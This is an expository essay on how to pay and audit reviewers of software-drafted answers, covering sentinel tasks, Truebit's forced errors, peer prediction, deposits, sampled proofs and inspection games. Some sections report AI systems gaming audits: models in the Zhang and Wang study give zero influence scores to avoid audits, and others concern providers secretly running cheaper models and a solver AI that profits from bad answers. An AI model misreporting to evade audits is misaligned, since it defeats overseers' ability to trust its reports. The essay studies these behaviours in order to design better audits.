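In Yin and colleagues' model, a reviewer who finds no error always accepts the draft. A real reviewer could instead reject every draft unread. This earns nothing where the reviewer has to supply the correct answer, such as a figure from a company's accounts. But if the question has only two possible answers, such as whether a post breaks a website's rules, rejecting the draft amounts to giving the other answer. A reviewer who reverses every draft gets every planted error right and earns 1.25 per task on average for no effort, while a diligent reviewer earns 1 and spends 1 on effort. At p = 0.99, reversing every draft would also make 99% of the ordinary answers wrong.

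The principal can prevent this by including clean controls, which are sentinel tasks with a draft it knows to be right. Suppose half of the sentinels are planted errors, half are clean controls, and the principal pays the same bonus for a right answer on either kind. An idle reviewer is then right on half of the sentinels on average, whether they pass everything, reject everything or toss a coin for each draft. A diligent reviewer gets every clean control right and catches a share d of the planted errors, so is right on a share (1 + d)/2 of all sentinels.

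Effort therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by ρd/2, and the bonus has to be

2c/(ρd),

or 50 at a sentinel rate of 5%. A diligent reviewer's average pay is

ρ × (1 + d)/2 × 2c/(ρd) = c(1 + d)/d,

which is 2.25 at d = 0.8. Neither the base success rate nor the sentinel rate appears in it. The reviewer now has a rent of 1.25, which is the price of making it unprofitable to reject everything.

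Equal numbers of planted errors and clean controls are best when the two bonuses are equal. Having fewer planted errors makes it more attractive to pass everything, and having fewer clean controls makes it more attractive to reject everything. If planted errors are scarce, the principal can use fewer of them and pay a larger bonus on each. For example, planted errors on 1% of drafts with a bonus of 125, and clean controls on 4% with a bonus of 31.25, give the same incentives for the same average pay of 2.25.

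A diligent reviewer who sometimes rejects a right answer needs a slightly larger bonus. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of clean controls, the bonus at a 5% sentinel rate rises from 50 to about 53, and average pay rises from 2.25 to about 2.33.

This makes reviews worth buying at higher values of p. A review saves the principal 800(1 − p) on average, which exceeds its cost of 2.25 as long as p is below about 0.997. With pay for single right answers, the principal stops buying reviews at about 0.961. A better tool also no longer leaves the principal worse off, because the total cost per draft with review, 200(1 − p) + 2.25, falls as p rises.

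Paying for whole blocks of drafts costs even less on average, about 1.82 per draft, but the bonuses are far larger and the principal has to verify every answer. With sentinels, the bonus stays at 50 and the principal already knows the answers it needs, but the sentinels take up the reviewer's time without producing useful answers. At a sentinel rate of 5%, average pay is about 2.37 per ordinary draft.

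### Forced errors in Truebit

The same idea appeared earlier in Truebit, a system for outsourcing long computations from the Ethereum blockchain. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) start from the verifier's dilemma. A reward for checking doesn't solve it, because nobody can tell whether the verifier checked, and a reward for finding errors motivates only verifiers who expect to find some. Truebit therefore pays for finding errors and ensures that there are errors to find.

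About once in every 1,000 tasks, the system requires the solver, who does the computation, to submit a wrong result. A verifier who challenges one of these forced errors wins a jackpot. The jackpot has to cover the cost of checking all the tasks between forced errors, so if a check costs 1 and always finds the error, the jackpot must be at least 1,000. This limits how demanding the tasks can be, because the system never pays out more than a third of its jackpot fund. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the people who commission tasks would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation to cover verification.

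The system also has to keep the forced errors secret. The solver first commits to both a right and a wrong result. A random number then determines which one the solver submits. This number depends on both a secret that the solver fixed in advance and data from the next block of the blockchain, so the solver can't know the outcome when choosing tasks, and verifiers can't know it until the time for challenges has passed.

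Truebit deters verifiers from challenging everything by taking a deposit that they lose if they challenge a correct result. It sets the deposit above the average jackpot per task. In the running example, a reviewer who rejected every draft would win about 1.25 per task from planted errors, so losing about 1.3 for each wrongly rejected draft would make this unprofitable. The principal would then need no clean controls, and average pay would return to 1. But this is a fine, so it works only for reviewers with money to lose, and somebody has to establish that the rejected draft was correct.

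If several verifiers split a fixed jackpot, one person could register under many names and take most of it, so Teutsch and Reitwießner at least halve the total payout with each additional challenger. But this lets a saboteur challenge the same forced error a hundred times and reduce the jackpot to almost nothing. Honest verifiers might then leave, and the saboteur could submit a false result that nobody checks. As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner have verifiers pick tasks at random. With an average of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that at least one checks any given result is more than 99%.

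### When planted errors stop working

Sentinels give the reviewer a reason to check ordinary drafts only if the reviewer can't tell the two apart without checking. Yin and colleagues extend their theorem to reviewers who can partly guess which drafts are sentinels, replacing ρ with the reviewer's probability that an ordinary-looking draft is a sentinel. If this probability is zero, the incentive disappears.

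A reviewer who has only two effort levels may stop reading if some of the planted errors are recognizable at a glance. Suppose the reviewer recognizes a fifth of them under the contract with a sentinel rate of 5%, clean controls and a bonus of 50. Reading any other draft then adds only about 0.80 to the reviewer's average pay, so the reviewer stops reading and still collects the bonus on the recognized errors. The bonus has to rise to about 62 to restore the incentive. A principal who isn't sure how well its sentinels blend in should therefore pay somewhat more than the formula requires.

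When effort can vary continuously, the loss is more gradual. Yin and colleagues simulated reviewers who thought ordinary tasks were sentinels with probability 0.8ρ instead of ρ. The reviewers' answers gave less precise estimates, but these were still more precise than those from the methods without sentinels in the simulation.

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to plant errors. The principal can alter correct drafts, which is easy to do in large numbers, but the alterations may not resemble the software's real mistakes. For answers on a continuous scale, such as an estimated price, a small alteration may leave an answer that a careful reviewer would reasonably accept, while a large one is obvious. The principal can also reuse the software's past mistakes, which look natural but are limited in number. Because somebody caught all of these mistakes, they are probably easier to find than the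 ones reviewers miss.

The principal's right answers must also stay secret. A reviewer who has seen a sentinel before, or heard about it from a colleague, can answer it without reading, which affects the incentive in the same way as a planted error that is easy to spot. A principal that reuses a small stock of sentinels with the same group of reviewers will eventually have this problem.

Reviewers also should not be able to work out when no planted errors remain. Suppose the principal plants exactly one error in every batch of 20 drafts, and the reviewers know it. A reviewer who finds an error early can approve the rest of the batch unread. If the software rarely makes mistakes of its own, this reviewer reads only about 12 of the 20 drafts on average. Yin and colleagues avoid this by deciding independently at random whether to plant an error in each task, so a reviewer who finds one learns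 nothing about the next task.

Even perfectly disguised sentinels reward only the checks that would find them. Suppose a full review involves checking the arithmetic, which costs 0.3, and the sources, which costs 0.7. If all the planted errors are arithmetical, the reviewer will check the arithmetic on every draft and never check the sources. The principal would see a high catch rate on sentinels while sourcing errors went out unnoticed. The planted errors therefore have to include every kind of mistake the principal wants reviewers to look for.

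It matters less if planted errors are easier to correct than natural ones. Yin and colleagues give the example of proofreading, where most of the work is reading the text closely and fixing a mistake takes little time. An easily corrected planted error still works there, as long as finding it takes as much reading as finding a natural one.

### Audits that depend on what the agent reports

A principal who can run only a few audits may get worse results by aiming them where the agent's own report suggests they matter most. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when AI models explain their own answers. A model answers a question and then scores each part of the input from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. The auditor measures a part's influence by changing it, three times by default, and counting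 how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its score and the measured influence.

If each part's chance of an audit doesn't depend on the scores, the model does best to report the truth. But if the auditor checks each part in proportion to the importance the model claims for it, the model can avoid all audits, and so lose nothing, by giving every part a score of zero. True scores can lose points in an audit because three trials measure influence only roughly. For example, if changing a part alters the answer half the time, the true score is 0.5, but three trials can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the average loss from an audit is about 0.083.

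Zhang and his co-authors computed what a perfectly rational agent would do. When parts were audited in proportion to their scores, the agent reported 36.9% of the parts as having no influence when they did have some. When the auditor added a bonus for each reported part it checked, the agent instead gave scores of about 0.39 to parts that had no influence. When audits didn't depend on the scores, it reported everything truthfully. Spreading only 10% of the audit budget evenly across all the parts brought truthful reporting back to about 98%.

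Real models did not always choose the report with the highest expected payoff. Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a choice of possible reports. When the models saw both a description of the audit rule and the expected payoff of each report, they almost always switched between hiding and telling the truth as the rule changed. When they saw only the description, changing the rule had a much weaker effect.

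The equivalent mistake with a human reviewer would be to audit only the answers that the reviewer changed, on the grounds that a change could introduce a new error. A reviewer who passed every draft unread would then never face an audit. Sentinel tasks avoid this problem if the principal chooses them before the reviewer starts work. As the 10% rule shows, audits don't have to be fully independent of the reports, as long as the principal keeps enough audits that the reviewer can't avoid by reporting less.

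### Why agreement with peers is a poor substitute

Another way to save on audits is to ask two reviewers about the same task and pay them for agreeing, which economists call peer prediction and which needs no known answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares it with spot checks, using students who grade each other's essays as the main example. In its spot-check scheme, a teaching assistant also grades some of the essays. A student's reward depends on the assistant's grade if there is one and is constant otherwise. The lowest check rate that makes careful grading worthwhile is the effort of careful grading, measured in units of reward, divided by how much more a careful grader earns than a careless one when checked.

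Gao and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of peer-prediction schemes, paying students for agreement on the unchecked essays does not reduce the number of checks needed, because students can agree without reading. For example, they can all judge an essay by its length.

Suppose students give each essay a pass or a fail, and a student whose grade is checked earns 10 for matching the assistant. A careful student matches 90% of the time and a careless one half the time, and careful grading takes effort worth 1 per essay. Careful grading then earns 4 more per check, so checking 25% of the essays is enough. Now add a payment of 2 for matching a classmate on each unchecked essay. Careless students who all grade by length always agree and earn 2, while careful students make separate mistakes, agree 82% of the time and earn 1.64 on average. The assistant must now check about 31% of essays before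 the class is better off grading carefully than grading by length. At that rate, a student who grades carefully while everyone else grades by length still loses, because they agree with their classmates only half the time. The check rate must reach 40% before a single student gains by switching to careful grading.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute how general this result is. Gao and colleagues hold the reward for passing a check fixed, but raising it would reduce the number of checks needed. They also add up pay task by task, whereas a tournament that ranks workers by total score can get more effort for the same money. In simulations with tournament pay and moderate effort, Xu and colleagues found that two simple agreement schemes did better than spot-checking 60% of the tasks. But the simulated workers answered at random when they made no effort, so they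 had no easy way to agree. Xu and colleagues accept that shared signals that take little effort to notice remain a strong objection in practice. Their example is people who rate chatbot answers and find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

Reviewers of software-drafted answers have the strongest possible shared signal, because they see the same draft. At p = 0.99, two idle reviewers who approve the draft without reading it always agree. Two diligent reviewers agree about 99.7% of the time, because one sometimes catches an error that the other misses. Paying reviewers for agreement would therefore slightly reward idleness.

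Ordinary spot checks have a related weakness. If a free signal always gives the right grade, no amount of checking will induce a student to read the essay. Gao and colleagues note this and exclude it by assuming that a student who is certain to be checked would rather read the essay than rely on the signal. A draft that is right 99% of the time comes close to the case they exclude.

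## How should a fixed budget be divided between pay, audits and number of tasks?

With planted errors and clean controls, a diligent reviewer earns 2.25 per task on average, whether sentinels make up 5% of the tasks or half of them, because a principal who halves the sentinel rate has to double the bonus. But each sentinel costs something to prepare and takes up a review that could have gone to an ordinary draft, so the principal should use as few as the payment cap allows.

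The bonus is 2c/(ρd) and can't exceed the cap M, so the lowest possible sentinel rate is

ρ = 2c/(dM).

Suppose that M is 50 and that preparing a sentinel costs 5. The lowest sentinel rate is then 2/(0.8 × 50) = 0.05. Per task, the principal pays the reviewer 2.25 and spends 0.25 on sentinels, or 2.50 in all. A budget of 10,000 buys about 4,000 reviews, 3,800 of ordinary drafts and 200 of sentinels.

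With a base success rate of 0.99, outcome pay would require a bonus of 125, which exceeds the cap. Without a cap, it would cost an average of 124.75 per draft, so a budget of 10,000 would pay for about 80 reviews.

| Payment cap M | Lowest sentinel rate | Cost per task | Ordinary drafts reviewed for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 4.75 | 1,053 |
| 10 | 25% | 3.50 | 2,143 |
| 50 | 5% | 2.50 | 3,800 |
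| 500 | 0.5% | 2.275 | 4,374 |
| 5,000 | 0.05% | 2.2525 | 4,437 |

Most of the benefit of larger bonuses comes from the first increases in the cap. Raising it from 10 to 50 adds 1,657 reviews, but raising it from 50 to 5,000 adds only 637 more.

The principal may run out of known errors before it runs out of money. With a cap of 50, at least 2.5% of tasks must be planted errors. At p = 0.99, diligent reviewers would have found about 80 errors in 10,000 past drafts, which is enough for 3,200 tasks. To reach 4,000 tasks, the principal would have to use some errors twice.

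A principal with too few sentinels should cut the number of tasks instead of spreading the sentinels more thinly. With 100 sentinels among 4,000 tasks, the sentinel rate is 2.5%. If the bonus is 50, reading a draft adds 0.50 to the reviewer's expected pay and costs 1, so the reviewer reads nothing. If the principal puts the same 100 sentinels among 2,000 tasks and sends out the other drafts unread, the reviewer reads all 2,000.

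Which drafts the principal sends for review also matters a great deal. Take 19,000 drafts from the first section's mixture, in which a fifth look doubtful and are right 54% of the time, while the rest look routine and are right 99% of the time. Reviewing 3,800 drafts at random saves about 304,000 in errors, while reviewing the 3,800 doubtful ones saves about 1.4 million. If the principal reviews only doubtful drafts, the sentinels must look doubtful too. For drafts this bad, the principal could even replace sentinels with outcome pay, which costs 2.47 per review at p = 0.54, compared with 2.63 per ordinary draft for sentinels at a cap of 50. Sentinels become cheaper once p is above about 0.57.

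### Becker's argument for rare audits and large penalties

The economist Gary Becker made the general case for high stakes and few checks in his 1968 work on crime and punishment. Catching offenders uses up police and court time, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. A risk-neutral offender cares about the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, so the state can halve that chance, double the fine, and get the same deterrence at lower cost. The same reasoning applies until the fine reaches the largest the state can impose.

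Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who may misreport their circumstances to get a larger payment. They prove that if the penalty for a false report goes up, the principal can lower the chance of an audit in proportion without changing anyone's behavior, and so spend less on audits.

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a customer who pays a provider for text from a language model and can inspect the output at a cost. As in Ezra and colleagues' model, there is no best contract, because the customer can always save a little more by raising the payment and inspecting less often. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and it is, for several reasons besides the payment cap.

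Risk aversion makes rare audits with large bonuses more expensive. At a sentinel rate of 0.05%, the reviewer's bonus is 5,000, and 64% of diligent reviewers would have earned nothing after 1,000 tasks. Suppose the reviewer values each payment b at only 200 ln(1 + b/200), so that 50 is worth about 45 and 500 is worth about 250. At a sentinel rate of 0.5%, the bonus then has to be about 2,240 instead of 500, and average pay rises from 2.25 to about 10. Even with no cap on the bonus, the cheapest contract for this reviewer has a sentinel rate of about 4.6% and a bonus of about 62, so mild risk aversion can lead to much the same contract as a cap of 50.

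Another is that penalties also fall on people who did nothing wrong. If the principal could fine a reviewer for missing a planted error, the fine would have to be c/(ρd), which is 25 at a rate of 5% and 1,250 at a rate of 0.1%. Diligent reviewers miss a fifth of planted errors, so whatever the rate, they lose 0.25 per task on average, and the principal has to pay them 1.25 per task to make up for it. At the higher rate, the fines amount to a small, regular deduction. At the lower rate, about 18% of diligent reviewers pay at least one fine in 1,000 tasks, and a single fine takes everything they earned. Few people would sign such a contract, and I doubt a court would enforce it.

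A fine deters only to the extent that the principal can collect it. A fine of 1,250 deters a reviewer with savings of 200 no more than a fine of 200 would.

### How checking can use up the whole surplus

A principal that can't make audits rare may gain nothing from hiring someone, even when the work's value exceeds its cost. Saig and colleagues give a small example. A provider can do good work at a cost of 1 or poor work at no cost. The customer values good work at 2 and poor work at 0, so good work creates a surplus of 1. The customer can learn the quality only by inspecting, which costs 1 and always reveals it.

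To get good work, the customer has to inspect every time and pay the provider 1 when the work is good. It spends 2 in total, including inspection, to obtain something worth 2. If it doesn't inspect, the provider does poor work and the customer again gains nothing, so its best payoff is zero. The customer always does better in the ordinary model, where it sees the value of the work for free and can keep some of the surplus by offering the provider a share.

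If the customer could inspect one time in ten and pay 10 for passing, it would spend 1.10 on average and keep 0.90. But Saig and colleagues also consider a rule under which the customer can't pay more for work that passes inspection than for work it doesn't inspect. This fits cases where inspections mostly find faults and so lead to deductions. If the customer inspects with probability a, it now has to pay 1/a for all work that doesn't fail an inspection, and it spends 1/a + a. That is 2.50 if it inspects half the time and 2 if it always inspects, so random inspection no longer helps and the best payoff is zero again.

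A free first check can preserve some of the surplus. Suppose that good work passes it 90% of the time and poor work half the time, that no payment may exceed 2, and that the customer can't inspect at random. Paying on the first check alone would require a payment of 2.50, which is over the limit. The customer can instead inspect work only if it passes, and pay 1.11 if the inspection confirms that it is good. On average, the customer then spends 0.90 on inspections and 1 on pay, and keeps 0.10.

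Without the limit on payments, the customer would do better by inspecting only work that fails the first check and paying 10 if the inspection clears it. This costs 1.10 in total, because the first check replaces random selection as the way to keep inspections rare. In practice it is a bad idea, since a provider doing good work would gain by failing the first check on purpose. Saig and colleagues prove that when the two checks are independent, the cheapest contract for the most expensive action never needs to pay for more than one result of the first check and one result of the inspection. Without independence, or a small number of possible actions or results, even finding a near-optimal contract is computationally hard.

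### Deposits in place of audits

A deposit works like a fine collected in advance. *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing* (Liu, Ma and Zhang, 2021) studies a cloud server that runs computations for clients. The server puts down a deposit *D* for each task, and with probability *a* the client hires a trusted third party to run the computation again. If the results differ, the server loses the deposit and gets no wage. Otherwise it gets the wage *w* and its deposit back.

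Running the task properly costs the server c, so an honest server makes w − c. A server that makes up a result keeps the wage with probability 1 − a and loses the deposit with probability a, for an average of (1 − a)w − aD. Honesty pays if

a ≥ c/(w + D).

Suppose the wage, the cost of running the task, and the cost of running it again to check it are all 1. With a deposit of 1, the client has to check half of the tasks and spends 1.50 per task. With a deposit of 9, it checks a tenth of them and spends 1.10, and with a deposit of 99 it spends 1.01. The server gets no rent in any of these cases.

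The server's money is also limited. If it has 900 available for deposits, it can take 100 tasks at a time with a deposit of 9 on each, and the client pays for about 10 repeat computations. If it takes 900 tasks with a deposit of 1 on each, the client pays for about 450. Liu and colleagues work out how the server should divide its deposits and the clients their budgets when the server wants the highest total wage and the clients want the shortest wait for verification. At a fixed client budget, a larger deposit raises the wage. For example, with a deposit of 9, a client with 1.50 to spend per task can pay a wage of 1.40 and check 9.6% of the tasks.

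This works so well because a made-up result is almost never right. An idle reviewer's answer is usually right, so at p = 0.99, re-checks at the same rate would need a hundred times as much at stake. Deposits therefore don't replace sentinels for a reviewer of software-drafted answers.

A budget buys more reviews when the principal combines rewards with forfeits. Suppose the reviewer earns 50 for each sentinel answered correctly and forfeits 50 for each one answered wrongly. A right answer is then worth 100 more than a wrong one, so the sentinel rate can fall from 5% to 2.5%. A diligent reviewer gets nine sentinels in ten right and so earns an average of 1 per task after forfeits, which equals the cost of effort. The principal spends 1.125 per task, including the cost of sentinels, so 10,000 buys reviews of about 8,700 ordinary drafts instead of 3,800. A diligent reviewer can expect to lose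 50 two or three times in 1,000 tasks, so this arrangement requires a reviewer with a few hundred to spare.

### The penalty behind a sampled proof

Audits of language-model providers show that a provider must have a lot to lose if each audit is unlikely to catch cheating. A provider might secretly run a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or skip part of the computation. The customer can demand a cryptographic proof that the provider did the computation correctly, but proving all of it takes far more work than the computation itself. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, let the provider prove a random part. The provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the values passed between them before a random draw decides which chunks it has to prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which contain the question and the answer.

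Their largest test used Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which they divided into 163 chunks. Apart from the two end chunks, the provider proved 3 of the other 161, so a single false chunk had a 3/161 chance of exposure, or about 1.9%. For a risk-neutral provider, the penalty F has to satisfy

a × (3/161) × F > gain from cheating,

where a is the probability that the customer audits the request. The penalty has to exceed the gain 53.7 times if the customer audits every request, and 537 times if it audits one in ten. Lim and Yong, whose company plans to use the protocol, offer these figures as illustrations and not as a schedule of deposits.

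Another experiment measured the resources needed for more thorough checks on a smaller model, TinyLlama, with 45 chunks between the two ends. Each setting was run once.

| Random chunks proved | Seconds to commit and prove | Chance of exposing one false chunk | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 0 | No penalty is enough |
| 2 | 159.1 | 4.4% | 22.5 |
| 5 | 276.8 | 11.1% | 9 |
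| 10 | 324.7 | 22.2% | 4.5 |
| All 45 | 1,256.1 | 100% | 1 |

The customer can spend proving time on many requests or on a few. Proving five random chunks of every request exposes one false chunk 11.1% of the time, and so does proving one request in nine completely. The second plan takes about 195 seconds per request instead of 277, even if the provider still commits to every request and proves its end chunks. But a provider that falsifies 20 of a request's 45 chunks has a 96% chance of exposure under the first plan and only 11.1% under the second. Light checks of every request are therefore better against large cheats, but full checks of a few are better against small ones because they take less time.

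Large cheats are probably the greater worry because they save the provider the most money. Lim and Yong point out that faking a single value between two chunks makes both chunks false while saving very little computation. If a provider falsified 80 of the 161 chunks in the larger model, checking three random chunks would expose the cheating about 87% of the time, and a penalty of 1.15 times the gain would be enough to deter it.

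Sharing an audit among several requests can lead a customer to overestimate how well it deters cheating. Lim and Yong pack twelve requests into one proof, which cuts the proving time from about 99 seconds per request to about 15, but the twelve requests then share one random draw. A provider that falsifies the same chunk for all of them gains twelve times as much at the same risk of being caught, so the penalty has to be twelve times as large.

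### Which items to send for human labels

Often the principal wants an accurate overall estimate, such as the share of voters who approve of a speech, rather than a correct answer on every item, and uses people to correct an AI model's predictions. Yin and colleagues divide a budget for producing such an estimate. The estimate starts from the AI's prediction for every item. The principal then sends some items to people, who see the AI's answer and may correct it, and uses their corrections to estimate the AI's overall error. Each correction counts for more if the item had a small chance of selection or if people often miss errors, which makes the estimate right on average.

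The principal chooses the chance π of sending each item to a person, the sentinel rate ρ and the bonus b. Each labelled item costs a fixed payment w₀ plus the expected bonus, and each sentinel costs k to prepare. The total must stay within the budget B on average. As in the previous section's example, a worker's effort e is the chance of catching an error, and it equals ρb, capped at 1.

The chance of sending an item should be proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it. For a yes-or-no answer, that expected squared error is the chance that the AI is wrong. For the mixture of drafts above, this rule would select a doubtful draft about 6.8 times as often as a routine one. It would still select some routine drafts, because an estimate also has to account for their errors. A principal who only wanted to fix errors would ignore routine drafts when the budget was small.

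For a given sentinel rate ρ and fixed payment w₀, the best bonus is √w₀/ρ, which produces effort e = √w₀. Precision is proportional to the number of labels multiplied by effort, and each label costs w₀ + e², so the principal maximizes e/(w₀ + e²), which is largest at e = √w₀. The principal then spends as much on bonuses as on fixed payments. With a fixed payment of 0.25 and a sentinel rate of 5%, the bonus is 10 and effort is 0.5. Full effort would cost 1.25 per item instead of 0.50, so it is better to buy more labels of lower quality.

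Yin and colleagues also solve the opposite case, where the bonus is given and sentinels cost almost nothing to prepare. The best sentinel rate is then

ρ = [−w₀ + √(w₀(w₀ + b²))]/b².

With a fixed payment of 0.25, this gives a sentinel rate of 4.8% for a bonus of 10 and about 1% for a bonus of 50. Each formula takes the other quantity as given because a principal who could choose both could always halve the rate, double the bonus, keep the same effort and replace some sentinels with useful labels. This is Becker's argument again, and a payment cap again limits the bonus and so determines the rate, which is about 5% with a cap of 10.

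The budget formula in the main text adds the sentinel cost, ρk, only once, however many items people label. The printed algorithm charges it for each item but leaves out the expected bonus. If a sentinel costs 5 to prepare, the example above costs 0.75 per item: 0.25 each for the fixed payment, the bonus and the sentinels. A principal who followed the algorithm would budget 0.50 per item and overspend by half.

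Yin and colleagues tested the method with simulated workers on two real datasets, comparing it with alternatives that used no sentinels and paid enough to get an effort of 0.8. Their method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to estimate approval of the candidates' messages with the same precision, using a survey from after the 2020 US election. It needed about 70% less to estimate how a chemical change to proteins relates to a feature of their structure.

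The method plausibly saves money, since pay tied to accuracy is expensive when the AI is good, but the size of the saving is less certain. The simulated workers were formulas that respond to incentives as the theory assumes. If the simulations left the expected bonus out of the cost, and sentinels were cheap, the true cost of the method would be up to twice as high, and a saving of 80% would become about 60%. In a further test, the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when workers valued money at only 25% to 75% of what the principal assumed, and so made correspondingly less effort.

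### When the audit budget is too small to stop anyone

When audits depend on what people report, a small audit budget can fail completely. Das and colleagues study this in programmes such as benefits for people with few assets. In their model, applicants choose what to report, not how hard to work. Reporting a higher category brings a larger payment, and anyone whose report an audit finds false pays a penalty.

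Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 qualify for a payment of 3 and the rest for a payment of 1. A liar gains 2 and the penalty for a false claim is 5, so auditing 40% of claims for the higher payment is enough to deter lying. If everyone is honest, 100 people claim the higher payment and the agency needs only about 40 audits.

But if all 1,000 people claim it, 40 audits give each of them a 4% chance of an audit and an expected penalty of 0.20, so lying is profitable. Each liar makes it safer for the others to lie. Unless the agency can audit more than 400 people, everybody claiming the higher payment is a stable outcome under any audit rule. Das and colleagues' general threshold is the number of people multiplied by the gap between the two highest payments, divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the highest.

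An agency with capacity for slightly more than 400 audits can announce that it will use all of them on the higher claims if more than 100 people make such claims. Lying is then never worthwhile, however many others lie, and the agency carries out about 40 audits, a tenth of the capacity it has to maintain. Doubling the penalty to 10 would halve both the capacity needed and the number of audits carried out.

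Das and colleagues judge every audit rule by the worst stable outcome for the principal. If the agency could count on people to be honest whenever honesty is stable, 40 audits would be enough. Random sentinels avoid the problem because one reviewer's idleness doesn't lower another's chance of meeting a sentinel.

### Several agents, one budget

Agents can also compete for the same pay. In *Luce contracts*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2024) study agents who each work on a separate task and either succeed or fail. The principal pays them from a fixed budget and gains nothing from money left unspent. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the best contract always divides the whole budget among the agents who succeed.

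Suppose a principal has a budget of 1 for two agents, and a success probability of s costs an agent s². If the principal promises each agent a fixed 0.50 for success, each chooses a success probability of 0.25. If instead the agents split the budget when both succeed, and one who succeeds alone gets all of it, each chooses 0.40. If the principal pays only when both succeed, each agent's pay depends on the other's success, and the only stable outcome is that neither makes any effort. Letting an agent who succeeds alone take the whole budget works better than fixed payments because it also uses the money that the failed agent would have received. This contract spends 0.64 on average instead of 0.25, which is an advantage only because the principal can't keep unspent money.

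When agents are unequal, the principal may want to favour one of them. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the principal never needs more than a weight for each agent and a priority order. The successful agents with the highest priority share the budget in proportion to their weights.

Sharing the budget has almost no advantage over fixed pay when the base success rate is high. In Goel and Hann-Caruthers's model, an agent who makes no effort always fails. Suppose instead that two reviewers each work on drafts with a base success rate of p = 0.9. A diligent colleague succeeds 98% of the time, so a successful reviewer can expect 0.51 of the budget under the sharing rule, compared with a fixed 0.50.

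A principal that hires agents one after another can do better by basing each offer on the remaining budget. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* studies a principal that can offer a contract only if the remaining budget would cover its largest payment. In one example, the budget is 1, and the second of three agents will make the effort if the payments for two equally likely results add up to 1. If the first agent was paid half of the budget, the principal should offer the second 0.50 for either result. If the first agent was paid nothing, it should offer the second 1 for one result and nothing for the other. Half the time, the second agent is then paid nothing too, which leaves the whole budget needed to hire the third. This gives an average value of 2, compared with 5/3 when the principal fixes each agent's contract in advance.

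Even identical workers may need different contracts, because after one payment the remaining budget may be too small for the same contract but enough for a slightly different one. Any rule that sets each contract based only on the worker and the total budget, such as always offering the contract with the smallest maximum payment, can therefore be arbitrarily far from optimal.

A principal with 10,000 to spend and a cap of 50 hardly has to worry about this. It can keep sending out drafts until it has less than 55 left, which is the cost of one sentinel and its bonus. Its bill for 4,000 tasks would typically be within about 720 of the expected 10,000, so it might review a few hundred more or fewer drafts than planned. If the bonus were 5,000 instead, the same budget would run too low to continue after the first payment.

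## Will the principal carry out the audits it has announced?

Once sentinel tasks have persuaded the reviewer to work, the principal has an incentive to stop planting them. With a sentinel rate of 5% and a bonus of 50, the reviewer reads every draft. If the principal then secretly stops planting sentinels, it saves an average of 2.50 per task, and the reviewer keeps reading for a while. But a reviewer who expects the principal to do this won't read any drafts from the start.

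The last two sections assumed commitment, meaning the principal can bind itself in advance to audits it would later rather skip. *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Khalil, 1991) gives two reasons why such a promise is hard to enforce. If the announced audit probability lies between zero and one, outsiders can't easily tell whether the principal is sticking to it. And a principal that has to audit can still save money by auditing carelessly.

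### When neither side can commit

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Suppose the principal pays a flat 10 for each draft reviewed. An inspection costs 0.5 and shows whether the reviewer did the work, and the principal withholds the 10 if the reviewer was idle. If the principal never inspects, the reviewer always idles. The principal then inspects every time, so the reviewer starts working and the principal stops inspecting. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random.

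Idling saves the reviewer 1 and loses 10 if the principal inspects, so the reviewer is indifferent when the principal inspects 10% of the time. An inspection costs the principal 0.5 and recovers 10 if the reviewer was idle, so the principal is indifferent when the reviewer idles 5% of the time. In general,

inspection rate = agent's saving from idling / agent's loss if caught,

idling rate = cost of an inspection / principal's gain from catching an idler.

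Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this result for citizens tempted by crime and the inspectors who police them.

A larger penalty may therefore not reduce idling. Suppose that a reviewer caught idling also loses a professional licence, which is worth 10 to the reviewer and nothing to the principal. The inspection rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the reviewer still idles 5% of the time. The principal spends less on inspections but saves nothing overall, because it catches half as many idlers and so recovers half as much pay.

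Agents idle less if the principal collects the penalty. If the extra 10 is a fine paid to the principal, catching an idler is worth 20 and the idling rate falls to 2.5%. Khalil likewise finds that cheating and auditing both approach zero as a penalty paid to the principal grows. Cheaper inspections also reduce idling, but less reliable ones increase it. If an inspection exposes an idler only half the time, as it might in the imperfect-detection game of *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the idling and inspection rates both double.

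The base success rate p matters again, even though the inspection reveals effort directly. At the stable outcome, the principal spends an average of 10 per draft, since it is indifferent between inspecting and paying without inspecting. With pay of w, it spends w on average and the reviewer idles with probability 0.5/w. A review is worth 800(1 − p), so the best w is the square root of 400(1 − p). At p = 0.9 this is about 6.3, and the reviewer idles 8% of the time. At p = 0.99 it is 2, and the reviewer idles 25% of the time. As errors become rarer, the principal pays less for reviews, so it has less to recover by catching an idler.

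### A solver and an auditor that learn together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two AI models that train together. One model, the solver, answers questions and gains Ω from a bad answer, such as a plausible guess. If the other model, the auditor, checks the answer, the solver gets a reward r_A for a good answer and r_M for a bad one. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for each audit, and loses a further r_fp if the answer turns out to be good. At the mixed equilibrium,

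audit rate = Ω/(r_A − r_M),

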